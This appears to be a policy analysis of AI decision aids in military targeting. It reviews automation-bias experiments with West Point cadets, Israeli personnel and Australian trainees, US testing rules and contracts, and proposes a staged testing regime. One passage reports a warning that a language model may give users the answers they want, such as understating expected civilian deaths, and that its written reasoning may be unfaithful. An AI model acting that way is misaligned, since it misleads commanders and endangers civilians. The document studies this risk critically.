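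Performance on mysteries, such as an enemy's intentions, can be partly measured over many cases. Nobody can say whether a single forecast of those intentions was sound, but a tester can compare hundreds of forecasts with what the opposing team in an exercise did. The tester can also have two staffs, one with the software and one without, plan against the same live opponents and compare how often each succeeds. The results would apply only to opponents like those in the exercise, just as any error rate applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured.

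Fit also has a weakness with language models. Pfaff wants plausible, coherent explanations, and language models are very good at producing these whether or not they are true. Commanders who judge a system by these qualities while using it could easily overrate it, as the CADET judges may have done with the neater copies of the human plans. Pfaff would answer that feedback from events corrects the impression. That may happen over a long campaign, but on the first day of a war there has been no feedback yet. A commander also cannot undo a strike on the wrong building the way a predator can try again after missing its prey.

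Pfaff's third question, about changing course, adds the most to a measure of reliability. A program could draft excellent plans from the information it first receives and still harm its users if they stuck to the plan after the situation changed. An exercise could test this by destroying a bridge halfway through and timing how long each staff took to notice and issue new orders. Pfaff does not say what result would count as a poor fit, and without such a threshold a commander could approve almost any system that the staff liked.

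## What experiments with soldiers and cadets show about following advice

How staff respond when a tool is wrong matters more than whether they like it, but researchers have rarely measured this in military personnel. Three recent experiments, with American cadets, Israeli personnel and Australian trainee officers, found less automation bias than the accounts from Gaza and Central Command suggest. But in the American and Australian experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to ignore it. The Israeli experiment measured how often people approved strikes, not how often they caught mistakes.

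### Aircraft identification at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to use the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and the cadet could keep or change the original one. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

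For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used data from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which reports the same experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. They selected the 702 who had been to university and were no older than 25. One of their hypotheses, according to Defense One (2026), was that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty output. The cadets were less inclined to trust it, but a survey of about 12 minutes, taken for a little course credit, could hardly reproduce those pressures.

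| | Cadets | Public | Share of which trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed wrong AI advice** | 3.9% | 9.0% | Easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
| **Followed wrong AI advice (model estimate)** | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easy trials with wrong AI advice |
| **"Rejected" right AI advice** | 44.4% | 45.1% | Easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
| **Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested"** | 8.5% | 11.7% | All trials with such an adviser, human or AI |
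| **Changed answer, adviser "still undergoing testing"** | 4.6% | 11.4% | All trials with such an adviser, human or AI |

The paper doesn't state it, but the number of trials makes it fairly clear that the 3.9 per cent is a share of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easy rounds, and an AI should have advised them in four-ninths of these, or about 524. That is close to the 516 trials used to calculate the percentage, 20 of which had errors.

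The model covers only trials with wrong advice, about half the total, so its estimates are roughly twice as high as the rates for all trials. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its estimates are more useful to a commander, who wants to know how often people follow the software when it is wrong. Cadets adopted wrong advice about one time in 12, and members of the public nearly one time in five. The cadets' rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, but even the top of that range is below the public's rate.

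The 44.4 per cent figure is much less informative. Kahn and colleagues count a trial as algorithm aversion if the advice was correct and the participant did not switch to it. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to include those in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the advice. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the experiment and received correct advice on 100 aircraft, they would already have had the right answer for 77 of them. All 77 would count as algorithm aversion, even though the cadets had not rejected the advice.

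A rough calculation suggests that the cadets used the advice fairly well. If the advice was right in half of the 516 trials, they switched to the right answer in 29 of those 258 trials and kept their first answer in the other 229. At their practice accuracy, about 59 of their first answers in these trials would have been wrong, so they corrected about half of them. In the trials with wrong advice, about 199 of their first answers would have been right, and they abandoned only 20. The time limit probably made their first answers less accurate than in practice, so they may have corrected a smaller share of their errors. Still, the calculation gives little support to the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

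### Why the cadets did better than the public

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools, and the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on questions about how AI works. They also slightly disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public on balance agreed.

Another explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, about the same as guessing. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, even from an adviser who is also guessing, so it seems harsh to call this a bias. The gap remains large after the model adjusts for practice scores, which suggests that skill was not the whole reason. But the groups also differed in other ways. The public respondents were mostly not American, and they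 took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had seen a chatbot make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training made the difference.

The published error rates also come only from the easy rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was hidden, so participants sometimes couldn't check the advice. Excluding these rounds makes sense if the aim is to identify clear mistakes. But an officer who receives a name from Lavender or a building from Maven often has too little independent information to tell whether the software is right, as participants sometimes did in the harder rounds.

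### A claim of testing that meant nothing

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, because the cadets responded to evidence about the adviser's quality rather than to whether it was a machine.

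The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice would be right, so the adviser described as "extensively tested" was wrong as often as the other one. That one-sentence description nearly doubled the cadets' willingness to change their minds. Trusting a tested adviser more is generally sensible, but half the advice here was wrong, so some of the extra changes presumably introduced errors.

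The cadets can't be blamed for believing the instructions, and an officer who hears from a developer or a general that a system is proven is in much the same position. The officer can't check the claim if nobody has published an error rate. False claims of testing may be especially likely to mislead people who pay attention to evidence of testing. The matched sample of the public hardly responded to the description, but people in the full sample of 9,000 did switch more often when the instructions called the adviser extensively tested, so the effect is not limited to West Point.

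The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The cadets' overall rate of switching is 6.5 per cent in the paper's text but 14 per cent in its summary table, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a task much closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they built a replica of a military AI system that supports targeting decisions and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the paper online in July. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the design as a survey experiment in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts.

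Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when the information was more detailed. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

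These results seriously challenge the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. The sample was large and consisted of military personnel from a country whose army had used such software in a recent war. Shereshevsky is right that legal scholars have often asserted without evidence that automation bias affects targeting.

But the experiment compared trust in software with trust in people, not with the software's accuracy. Suppose that officers approve 95 per cent of the strikes that analysts propose and 90 per cent of those that software proposes. They are warier of the software, but if a quarter of its proposals are wrong, they are still approving far too many. If the software is more accurate than the analysts, the officers' extra caution could make their decisions worse.

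Approval rates also do not show whether people catch wrong advice. Suppose two groups of officers each review the same 100 proposed targets, of which 80 are military and 20 are civilian. Officers who believe that analysts chose the targets approve 70, of which 60 are military and 10 are civilian. Officers who believe that software chose them approve only 60. Their approval rate is 60 per cent whether the ten extra targets they reject are all civilian, which would prevent every mistaken strike, or all military, which would prevent none.

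The effect of explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. An explanation helps if officers approve more strikes because it lets them confirm that the target is military, but it makes wrong advice more dangerous if they approve more because the screen looks more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. To tell which happened, researchers would need to give participants explanations for both right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each they approved.

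### Labels on an Australian gunner's screen

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues gave people wrong advice and scored their decisions. In 2024 they showed short videos to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon. A stranger came into view carrying a rifle, a pistol-like gun, a camera or a phone, and the trainee had about 20 seconds to shoot or hold fire. Shooting counted as correct if the stranger had a weapon.

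Some videos had labels like those from image-recognition software, and the researchers made some of the labels wrong. After a first round with 54 trainees, they suspected that the objects had been too easy to see, so they blurred and darkened the videos for a second round with 27 more trainees.

| Label on the video | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
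| **Correct** | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| **None** | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| **Wrong** | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. With blurred videos the trainees even did best when the labels were wrong, which was presumably chance. (The report attributes these percentages to one of its two sets of videos, but they average out to the overall rates for both.)

The experiment was too small to rule out a harmful effect. Each of the 54 trainees in the first round made 12 decisions, or about 216 for each kind of label if the kinds were equally common, so the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong labels has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Wrong labels could have lowered the trainees' accuracy by 10 or 11 points without producing a significant result. The margin is wider for the blurred videos, where one would most expect labels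 to matter.

The camera, which had an unusual shape, caused far more errors than the labels did. In the researchers' model of the clear videos, the chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when a stranger in military clothing carried a rifle but 32 per cent when he carried the camera. This implies that about two-thirds of the trainees would have shot a man holding a camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trainees tended to hesitate before shooting. They seem to have misread their own percentages as the share of armed strangers whom the trainees shot. The percentages fit the model better as the share of shots that were justified.

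A correct label would have been most useful on the camera, because the trainees so often misidentified it by eye. The model estimates a single average effect for labels on all objects in a set of videos, so it cannot show whether labels helped trainees identify the camera. If the trainees ignored a correct label on it, their algorithm aversion did the most harm there. Most of them remained confident in their decisions even when they were wrong.

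The trainees had reasons to disregard the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing had warned them that labels could be inaccurate. Many trainees also said that they stopped trusting the AI as soon as they noticed its first mistake. Since half the labels were wrong, this distrust was close to what the AI's accuracy warranted. The researchers recommend that future experiments use labels that are about 80 per cent accurate.

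### An earlier experiment with more reliable advice

An older experiment suggests why that change would matter. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. Some automated aids only organised the relevant information, while others recommended a choice. The aids were right 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

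People decided faster with a correct aid than with no aid. The harm done by a wrong aid depended on whether it gave information or a recommendation, and on how accurate it usually was. With the 80 per cent aids, wrong recommendations reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more than wrong information did. With the 60 per cent aids, both kinds of error did harm. A likely reason is that people who receive a ready-made choice from a fairly reliable aid have less reason to examine the data behind it, whereas those who receive only organised information still have to work out the answer.

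This experiment adds to the three military ones because it varied how reliable the advice was. It suggests that people could resist advice that is wrong half the time and still follow the mistakes of a more reliable system. However, the sample was small, at 18 people, and a laboratory simulation is very different from a command post.

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* describes a later experiment with a similar task, in which the software recorded whether participants opened a window that let them verify the advice. This is useful because none of the percentages from West Point, Israel or Australia separates people who checked the advice from people who agreed without checking it.

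### Why officers may still rely on software in war

Errors in the reports of heavy reliance could explain why they differ from the experiments. Kahn and colleagues write that early accounts from Gaza of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted. They base this on one newspaper investigation, and it does not disprove an officer's first-hand testimony that he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

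Even if they are right, the experiments would be of little use for understanding Gaza, because commanders would have decided how much to rely on the software. Kahn and colleagues recognise that orders can produce over-reliance without any automation bias, and say that the fault would then lie with the organisation's procedures rather than the individual's judgement. The harm to people at a wrongly chosen target is the same either way, but the distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since training officers to be more sceptical will not help much if their orders forbid them to act on their doubts.

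Workload could have a similar effect. The cadets judged ten aircraft, one at a time, with nothing else to do. Some of the Australians complained that their videos were too slow and lacked urgency. An officer with 40 targets to review in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each, but one with 400 has 72 seconds. The second officer may check much less than the first, even without trusting the software more.

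Habit is harder to reproduce in an experiment that lasts a few minutes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A cadet who received nine pieces of advice had about one chance in 500 of seeing no mistake, but an officer whose software is right 98 per cent of the time has about two chances in three of seeing no mistake in 20 recommendations. After several weeks, the officer may start to feel that checking is a waste of time.

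Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied this problem in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants used an aid that worked correctly many times, and the researchers then examined how they coped with its first failure. In the Australian experiment, nobody went long without encountering an error, because the labels were wrong so often.

Trust also depends on whether users can see the mistakes. The Australian trainees lost trust quickly because they could compare a label with the object in the stranger's hand. An officer who approves a strike on a house may never learn who was inside, so he might trust the system more after each error.

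The three military experiments also tested only how people respond to advice they receive, not whether they fail to act when no alert comes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure such failures, because cadets had no chance to revise their answers in the rounds without advice. In the Australian videos without labels, trainees could see that the software was labelling nothing, which is different from working with software that labels most objects and misses one.

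Some staff at Central Command reportedly relied on Maven for warnings it never gave, and a willingness to reject bad recommendations would not have protected them. The closest evidence comes from air traffic control. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, and that their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. They did marginally worse with automation that tended to miss conflicts than with automation that tended to give false alarms. When the software misses a conflict, controllers can still see the two aircraft converging on the screen, but an officer looking at an outdated record of a building may see no sign that it is wrong.

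## What "the human decides" means in rules and contracts

Eleven days after the Minab strike, Admiral Brad Cooper, whose command had carried it out, wrote on X that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could reduce hours or even days of work to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), which recommends such tools for other military jobs, quotes the post at the start. In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

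The phrase "the human decides" means that only a person has the legal authority to order an attack. It also implies that this person will answer for a mistaken attack and can tell when the software is wrong. An officer can have the authority and be answerable without being able to catch an error. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could have held fire, and an inquiry examined their decision, but they had one minute to decide and their display showed the plane as an incoming missile.

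Lauren Kahn, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, describes a case where the Navy deliberately separates responsibility from control. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than a person can. The flight manual tells pilots to try to "remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely. The pilot is still responsible, as Kahn notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025).

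This arrangement makes sense because aircraft launch constantly and everyone on deck can see a bad launch, so the Navy has good reason to trust the computer. But an officer approving a list of buildings seldom finds out which entries were wrong.

### What a person needs to catch an error

To catch a wrong recommendation, a person needs enough time to examine it, information from a source other than the software, knowledge of how the software tends to fail, and the freedom to refuse. A shortage of one is hard to make up with the others. Suppose an officer has time to examine half of the wrong recommendations, independent evidence contradicts 60 per cent of those, the officer recognises the problem in 80 per cent of the contradicted cases, and commanders accept 90 per cent of the resulting refusals. The officer will then stop about 22 of every 100 errors. Without independent evidence, the officer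 will stop none, however much time there is.

The best-known figure in favour of Maven shows how sharply the staff time spent on each target can fall. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two groups handled the same number of targets, each target received a hundredth of the staff time. Much of the lost time was probably spent copying and retyping, which software does better. But someone who retypes a record also reads it, and may notice signs of an error, such as a playground at a site listed as a barracks.

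Several people can review a strike without having any information independent of the software. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which an analyst picks a target from a list ranked by software. The target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for new options using only the forces already nearby. The software proposes a bomb with a larger blast and updates its estimate of civilian harm, and the analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra risk. All three use their judgement, but the list, the options and the estimate come from one program. If the program has missed an occupied house, all three will base their judgement on a wrong estimate.

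Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that a language model may give its users the answers they want, for instance by understating expected civilian deaths when a higher figure would complicate the mission. They base their list of technical failures on experiments with advanced models, not on military operations, so we don't know how often this happens in a headquarters. An officer who had never heard of the problem would have little reason to look for it.

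Orders can remove the freedom to refuse the software's recommendations, as some of Lavender's users said theirs did. Even a milder rule that requires officers to explain only their disagreements with the software makes agreeing easier than refusing.

### The case for the disclaimer

A disclaimer that software only aids a human decision has advantages. It keeps responsibility with commanders, who know the mission and the rules of engagement. Without it, an officer could blame the program for a mistake while the company blamed the officer. Armed forces already decide who is responsible when a ship runs aground or a plane crashes, and Kahn expects them to do the same for accidents with autonomous systems. A company could hardly accept responsibility for each strike without gaining some say over the targets, which few people would want.

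The disclaimer also tells users to check. Officers who know they will answer for a mistake have a reason to check more carefully and to ask for better evidence about their tools. A general who asks for that evidence may get it, but a junior analyst on a night shift probably won't.

The instruction to check is too vague to help much. After the Minab strike, Palantir said that it was not responsible for identifying deficiencies in intelligence. If that statement had been on the screen before the strike, next to the age of the imagery, staff would have known what they had to do themselves.

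The Pentagon has written a more useful rule for code produced by AI tools. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the rule, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, much as commanders do for strikes. But the instruction also classes the code as unverified input, lists the faults reviewers must look for and requires a record of which models and versions the developers used. A similar instruction for target recommendations could require an officer to check the date of the newest image, the source of the building's description and any disagreement between sources.

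Kahn writes that putting a human in the loop "engenders a false sense of security", but she defends the American policy of requiring appropriate human judgement. She argues that armed forces, unlike most sellers of software, can control how people use the software through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. Her defence therefore depends on someone doing the testing and training.

### What contracts with AI companies settle

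Contracts for AI have mostly dealt with who controls the software, not how often it is wrong. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after President Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk.

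The guarantee on weapons would probably not have restricted Claude's role in Maven, because people approve the targets there. Both sides were arguing about weapons that attack without a person involved, but the Pentagon was already using Claude in Maven, where the system's errors reach the battlefield when a person approves them.

In June 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says it requires companies to get approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This fits with commanders' responsibility, since a company that could switch off a system during a war would be making part of the decision. The rule could also delay a developer that had found a dangerous fault and wanted to disable the function responsible, but the Pentagon could ask for new error rates each time a company requests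 approval to modify the software.

### What someone must prove before fielding

At least four sets of American rules bear on whether someone must show that a decision aid works.

| Rule | Covers a decision aid that is not part of a weapon? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09 (2023)** | Probably not | Realistic operational tests before fielding, with no numerical pass mark |
| **AI principles (2020) and memo on responsible AI (2021)** | Yes | Testing and monitoring in general terms |
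| **Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act** | Yes, if it is a "major" system | An assessment by January 2028, even if the system is already in use |
| **NSPM-11 (2026)** | Yes | Tests of security and reliability |

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the most detailed requirements. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that identify potential targets, point them out to an operator or rank the ones selected, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. The directive therefore regulates decision-support software when it is part of a weapon system. It covers Patriot's classification of an approaching aircraft, but may not cover the same classification program on a headquarters computer.

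Whether the directive covers Maven depends on the term "weapon system", which is defined in a separate Pentagon dictionary. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover decision aids. This is the more natural reading for a program that only displays a list, but it is less convincing for one connected to the weapons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the functions of this kind of software include automatically creating and sending target assignments. If an officer can click on a proposed target and send its coordinates to a missile battery, one could reasonably argue that the program and the battery form a single semi-autonomous weapon system.

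The classification matters because the directive would require much of what was missing at Minab. The display would have to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. Staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence had apparently misunderstood which tasks were theirs. Training would have to cover the system's limits under realistic conditions, and the service that owned the software would have to watch for changes that required new tests.

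Extending the directive to decision aids would still leave gaps. Its standard is "sufficient confidence" that a system works, but it sets no limit on errors. It also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts semi-autonomous ones, which would include decision aids. The public cannot easily judge how well that approval process works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have been through the process, and an official who declined in 2023 to comment on individual systems.

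The broader AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 do cover decision aids. One requires that the safety, security and effectiveness of the department's AI be tested within well-defined uses and throughout its life. The principles do not specify who must do the testing or what happens after a failure. In 2021 a memo added six tenets on responsible AI, which encourage verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review of ten military AI projects, told NPR that the document is a memo and not a department instruction. Four of the ten officials she surveyed said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, KJZZ reports. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

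NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision aids. They would make one named person accountable for each engagement and have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. They would also require legal reviews of the software and keep logs and the model's written reasoning.

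Naming an accountable person would settle who answers for a mistake, but would not help that person find it. A duty to review carefully would help little unless commanders also limit how many targets one officer reviews in a shift. The logs would help more, because investigators and testers could see who had looked at what. A language model's written reasoning is less dependable, since it may not be what produced the recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways partly recognise this and suggest that the Pentagon buy only systems whose reasoning traces are faithful, but somebody would have to test whether they are.

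The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may be changing, however. The April 2026 revision, which Bloomberg reviewed, envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. In such systems, "the human decides" would mean only that a person could stop the software in time, and someone who missed an error would no longer even have approved the action. The revision also warns against relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the Bloomberg report. The revision calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

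### The testing office's powers

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, approves the test plans for weapons in major acquisition programmes and in any other programmes it has placed under its oversight.

The office has that power only over programmes on its list, and it has dropped nearly 100 of them since its staff cuts in May 2025. A service must still test a weapon that has been dropped, because the directive's testing rules apply whether or not the office oversees the programme. But the service can write the plan, run the test and judge the result without approval from the Pentagon's independent testers. If the directive doesn't cover a decision aid, any duty to test it would have to come from another rule.

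Even a refusal by the office has limited force. It rejected the Army's 2022 test plan for a DCGS-A component, but the Army went ahead anyway and later sent the product to units around the world. The refusal did leave a useful public record that nobody had established the product's accuracy.

### Section 1533 and the proposals for 2027

In December 2025 Congress required the Pentagon to assess AI more systematically. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), ordered the defense secretary to set up a team by 1 June 2026. The team must finish a standard assessment framework by 1 June 2027, and the secretary must use it to assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and security requirements, and the level of assessment must reflect the risk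 of each use.

The law clearly covers decision aids, because its definition of a "major" system includes those that support military operations or planning. To qualify, a system must also have at least 500 users a year and be connected with an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven has more than 100,000 users, so it should qualify. A specialised program that nominates targets for 300 analysts would not, although its mistakes could kill as many people. The number of users, while a reasonable guide to the importance of an office program, is a poor guide to the danger of a targeting program.

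Section 1533 also concentrates on AI models. Its required contents don't include measuring how users perform with a model, so a team could satisfy the law with a good score for the software alone. The law doesn't forbid using a system that has failed its assessment or not yet had one. It does require the Pentagon to brief Congress after each stage, so the committees can ask about these issues.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the team. The same office promotes Maven and is building a network of AI agents for commanders. The law names representatives from research, acquisition and information offices but not from DOT&E, though the secretary may add it. People who build and buy AI should be on the team because they know a lot about it. But the Army's count of Patriot's successes in 1991 shows why someone without a stake in the result should help set the standard.

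Another section of the 2026 act requires each intelligence agency to track how effective, safe and trustworthy its AI systems are, as Lawfare explains. The tracking could produce useful figures on the software that prepares intelligence for targeting, even where the military's own rules do not require such figures.

Congress may add to these rules in the 2027 act. The House Armed Services Committee has published proposals that include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An incident programme would be especially useful if it collected reports of wrong recommendations that people caught in time, as well as security breaches and disasters.

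The act had not become law by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and Congress still appeared to be negotiating it in early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control the armed services committees from 3 January 2027, so the provisions could change if the bill is not law by then.

### How subscriptions and prototypes can avoid a test

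An operational test influences the buyer most when it comes just before a decision that is hard to reverse. For a tank or a missile, that is the decision to move from a small first batch to full production. The Pentagon's 2012 decision to fully deploy DCGS-A came at a similar point, so officials had DOT&E's assessment, however generous, before they decided.

A subscription may never reach such a point. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so there is no factory to build and no first batch to produce. A command buys some licences, neighbouring commands ask for more, and officials raise the limit on the contract. Maven already had 20,000 active users in 2025, but the order to make it a formal programme came only after the war with Iran had begun. Each purchase could be reasonable without prompting anyone to ask for an error rate.

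The developer of a subscription product can change it every few weeks. Even if the Pentagon tests one version thoroughly, its staff may soon be using another. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate tests of later changes. A contract for a decision aid could include the same requirement, but the buyer would have to ask for it.

Prototype agreements let a force try an unfinished product quickly and discover that it is useless before spending much on it. They carry a different risk, which is that users may come to depend on a prototype and the decision to buy more may then rest on their enthusiasm. In 15 months, the Army's command system NGC2 went from a prototype contract to a deal worth up to $1.8 billion, with a large exercise in between. An exercise can serve as an operational test if independent evaluators score the system's advice, but otherwise it is closer to a long demonstration.

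The directive prevents this for weapons. It defines fielding as making a system available for operational use by any acquisition route, including prototyping, and it requires operational testing for all of them. Applying both rules to decision aids would close most of the gap without banning either kind of purchase. This would matter more now than a few years ago because, under the September instruction on software, the Pentagon must consider commercial products and subscriptions before developing anything new.

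### The case for speed and the reply

Officials have a serious argument for fielding these systems quickly. Soldiers who wait for a better tool must keep using the old one, and people make terrible mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on the hospital in Kunduz in 2015. They also note that the XVIII Airborne Corps' first experiment with Maven, in 2020, did not go especially well, yet by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. They recommend putting new decision aids into command centres during real operations, where users gain experience and engineers learn what to fix.

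Hegseth applied similar reasoning to counter-drone systems in a memo of 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. The memo does not concern decision aids, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds the same priority in NSPM-11, which it describes as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

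Critics reply that recommendations are harder to verify when there are more of them and they come faster, so speed weakens the human check meant to make it safe. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing now, before the framework under section 1533 is ready. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of the debate cites experts who doubt that the Pentagon has the staff, facilities and procedures to verify such systems independently. Some commanders are also cautious. AP reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must have confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

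Hegseth is right that delay does harm, but a commander can weigh that harm against the risk of error only if someone has measured the errors. Suppose a force makes 20 mistaken strikes a month with its old method, and a new tool would either cut this to 10 or raise it to 40. If the tool is good, testing it for two months before using it leads to 20 more mistaken strikes than using it immediately. If the tool is bad, the test prevents 40 mistaken strikes in those two months, and more for as long as the force would have kept using it. A force that does not count its errors may keep using a bad tool for years.

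Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend learning from real operations. This will reveal slow screens and missing maps, but it will reveal wrong targets only if somebody later establishes what was there. They also propose evaluation teams for the combatant commands. Those teams could do that work if they had the time and authority to follow up on strikes.

Hegseth's memo contains a possible compromise. It allows interim, time-limited approval of a counter-drone system when testing indicates low or manageable risk, so even this faster approval requires some evidence. A decision aid could receive similar approval for a stated task and number of users, and the approval would expire unless the command supplied error rates from actual use.

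## How to test a decision aid together with its users

A command can use error rates to decide whether to renew its approval of a decision aid only if someone knows how to measure them. One trial isn't enough, because a program that does well alone on last year's records may do badly on today's, or when a tired officer uses it. The sequence below puts the trials that could endanger people last.

| Stage | What the testers do | What they learn |
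|---|---|---|
| **1. State the claim** | Write down the task, users, conditions and tolerable error | What would count as failure |
| **2. Fix reference answers** | Establish the right answer to each case independently of the aid | Which outputs are wrong |
| **3. Compare** | Score people alone, the aid alone and people with the aid | Whether the aid improves decisions |
| **4. Plant errors** | Insert known faults, such as outdated records | How many faults the users catch |
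| **5. Run silently** | Feed the aid live data and hide its output from the staff | How it copes with live data |
| **6. Field within limits** | Restrict the places, tasks and number of cases | Whether the results hold in service |
| **7. Keep logs** | Record overrides and find out what happened afterwards | Whether the error rate is changing |
| **8. Retest** | Repeat the trials when the model, data or task changes | Whether the old results still apply |

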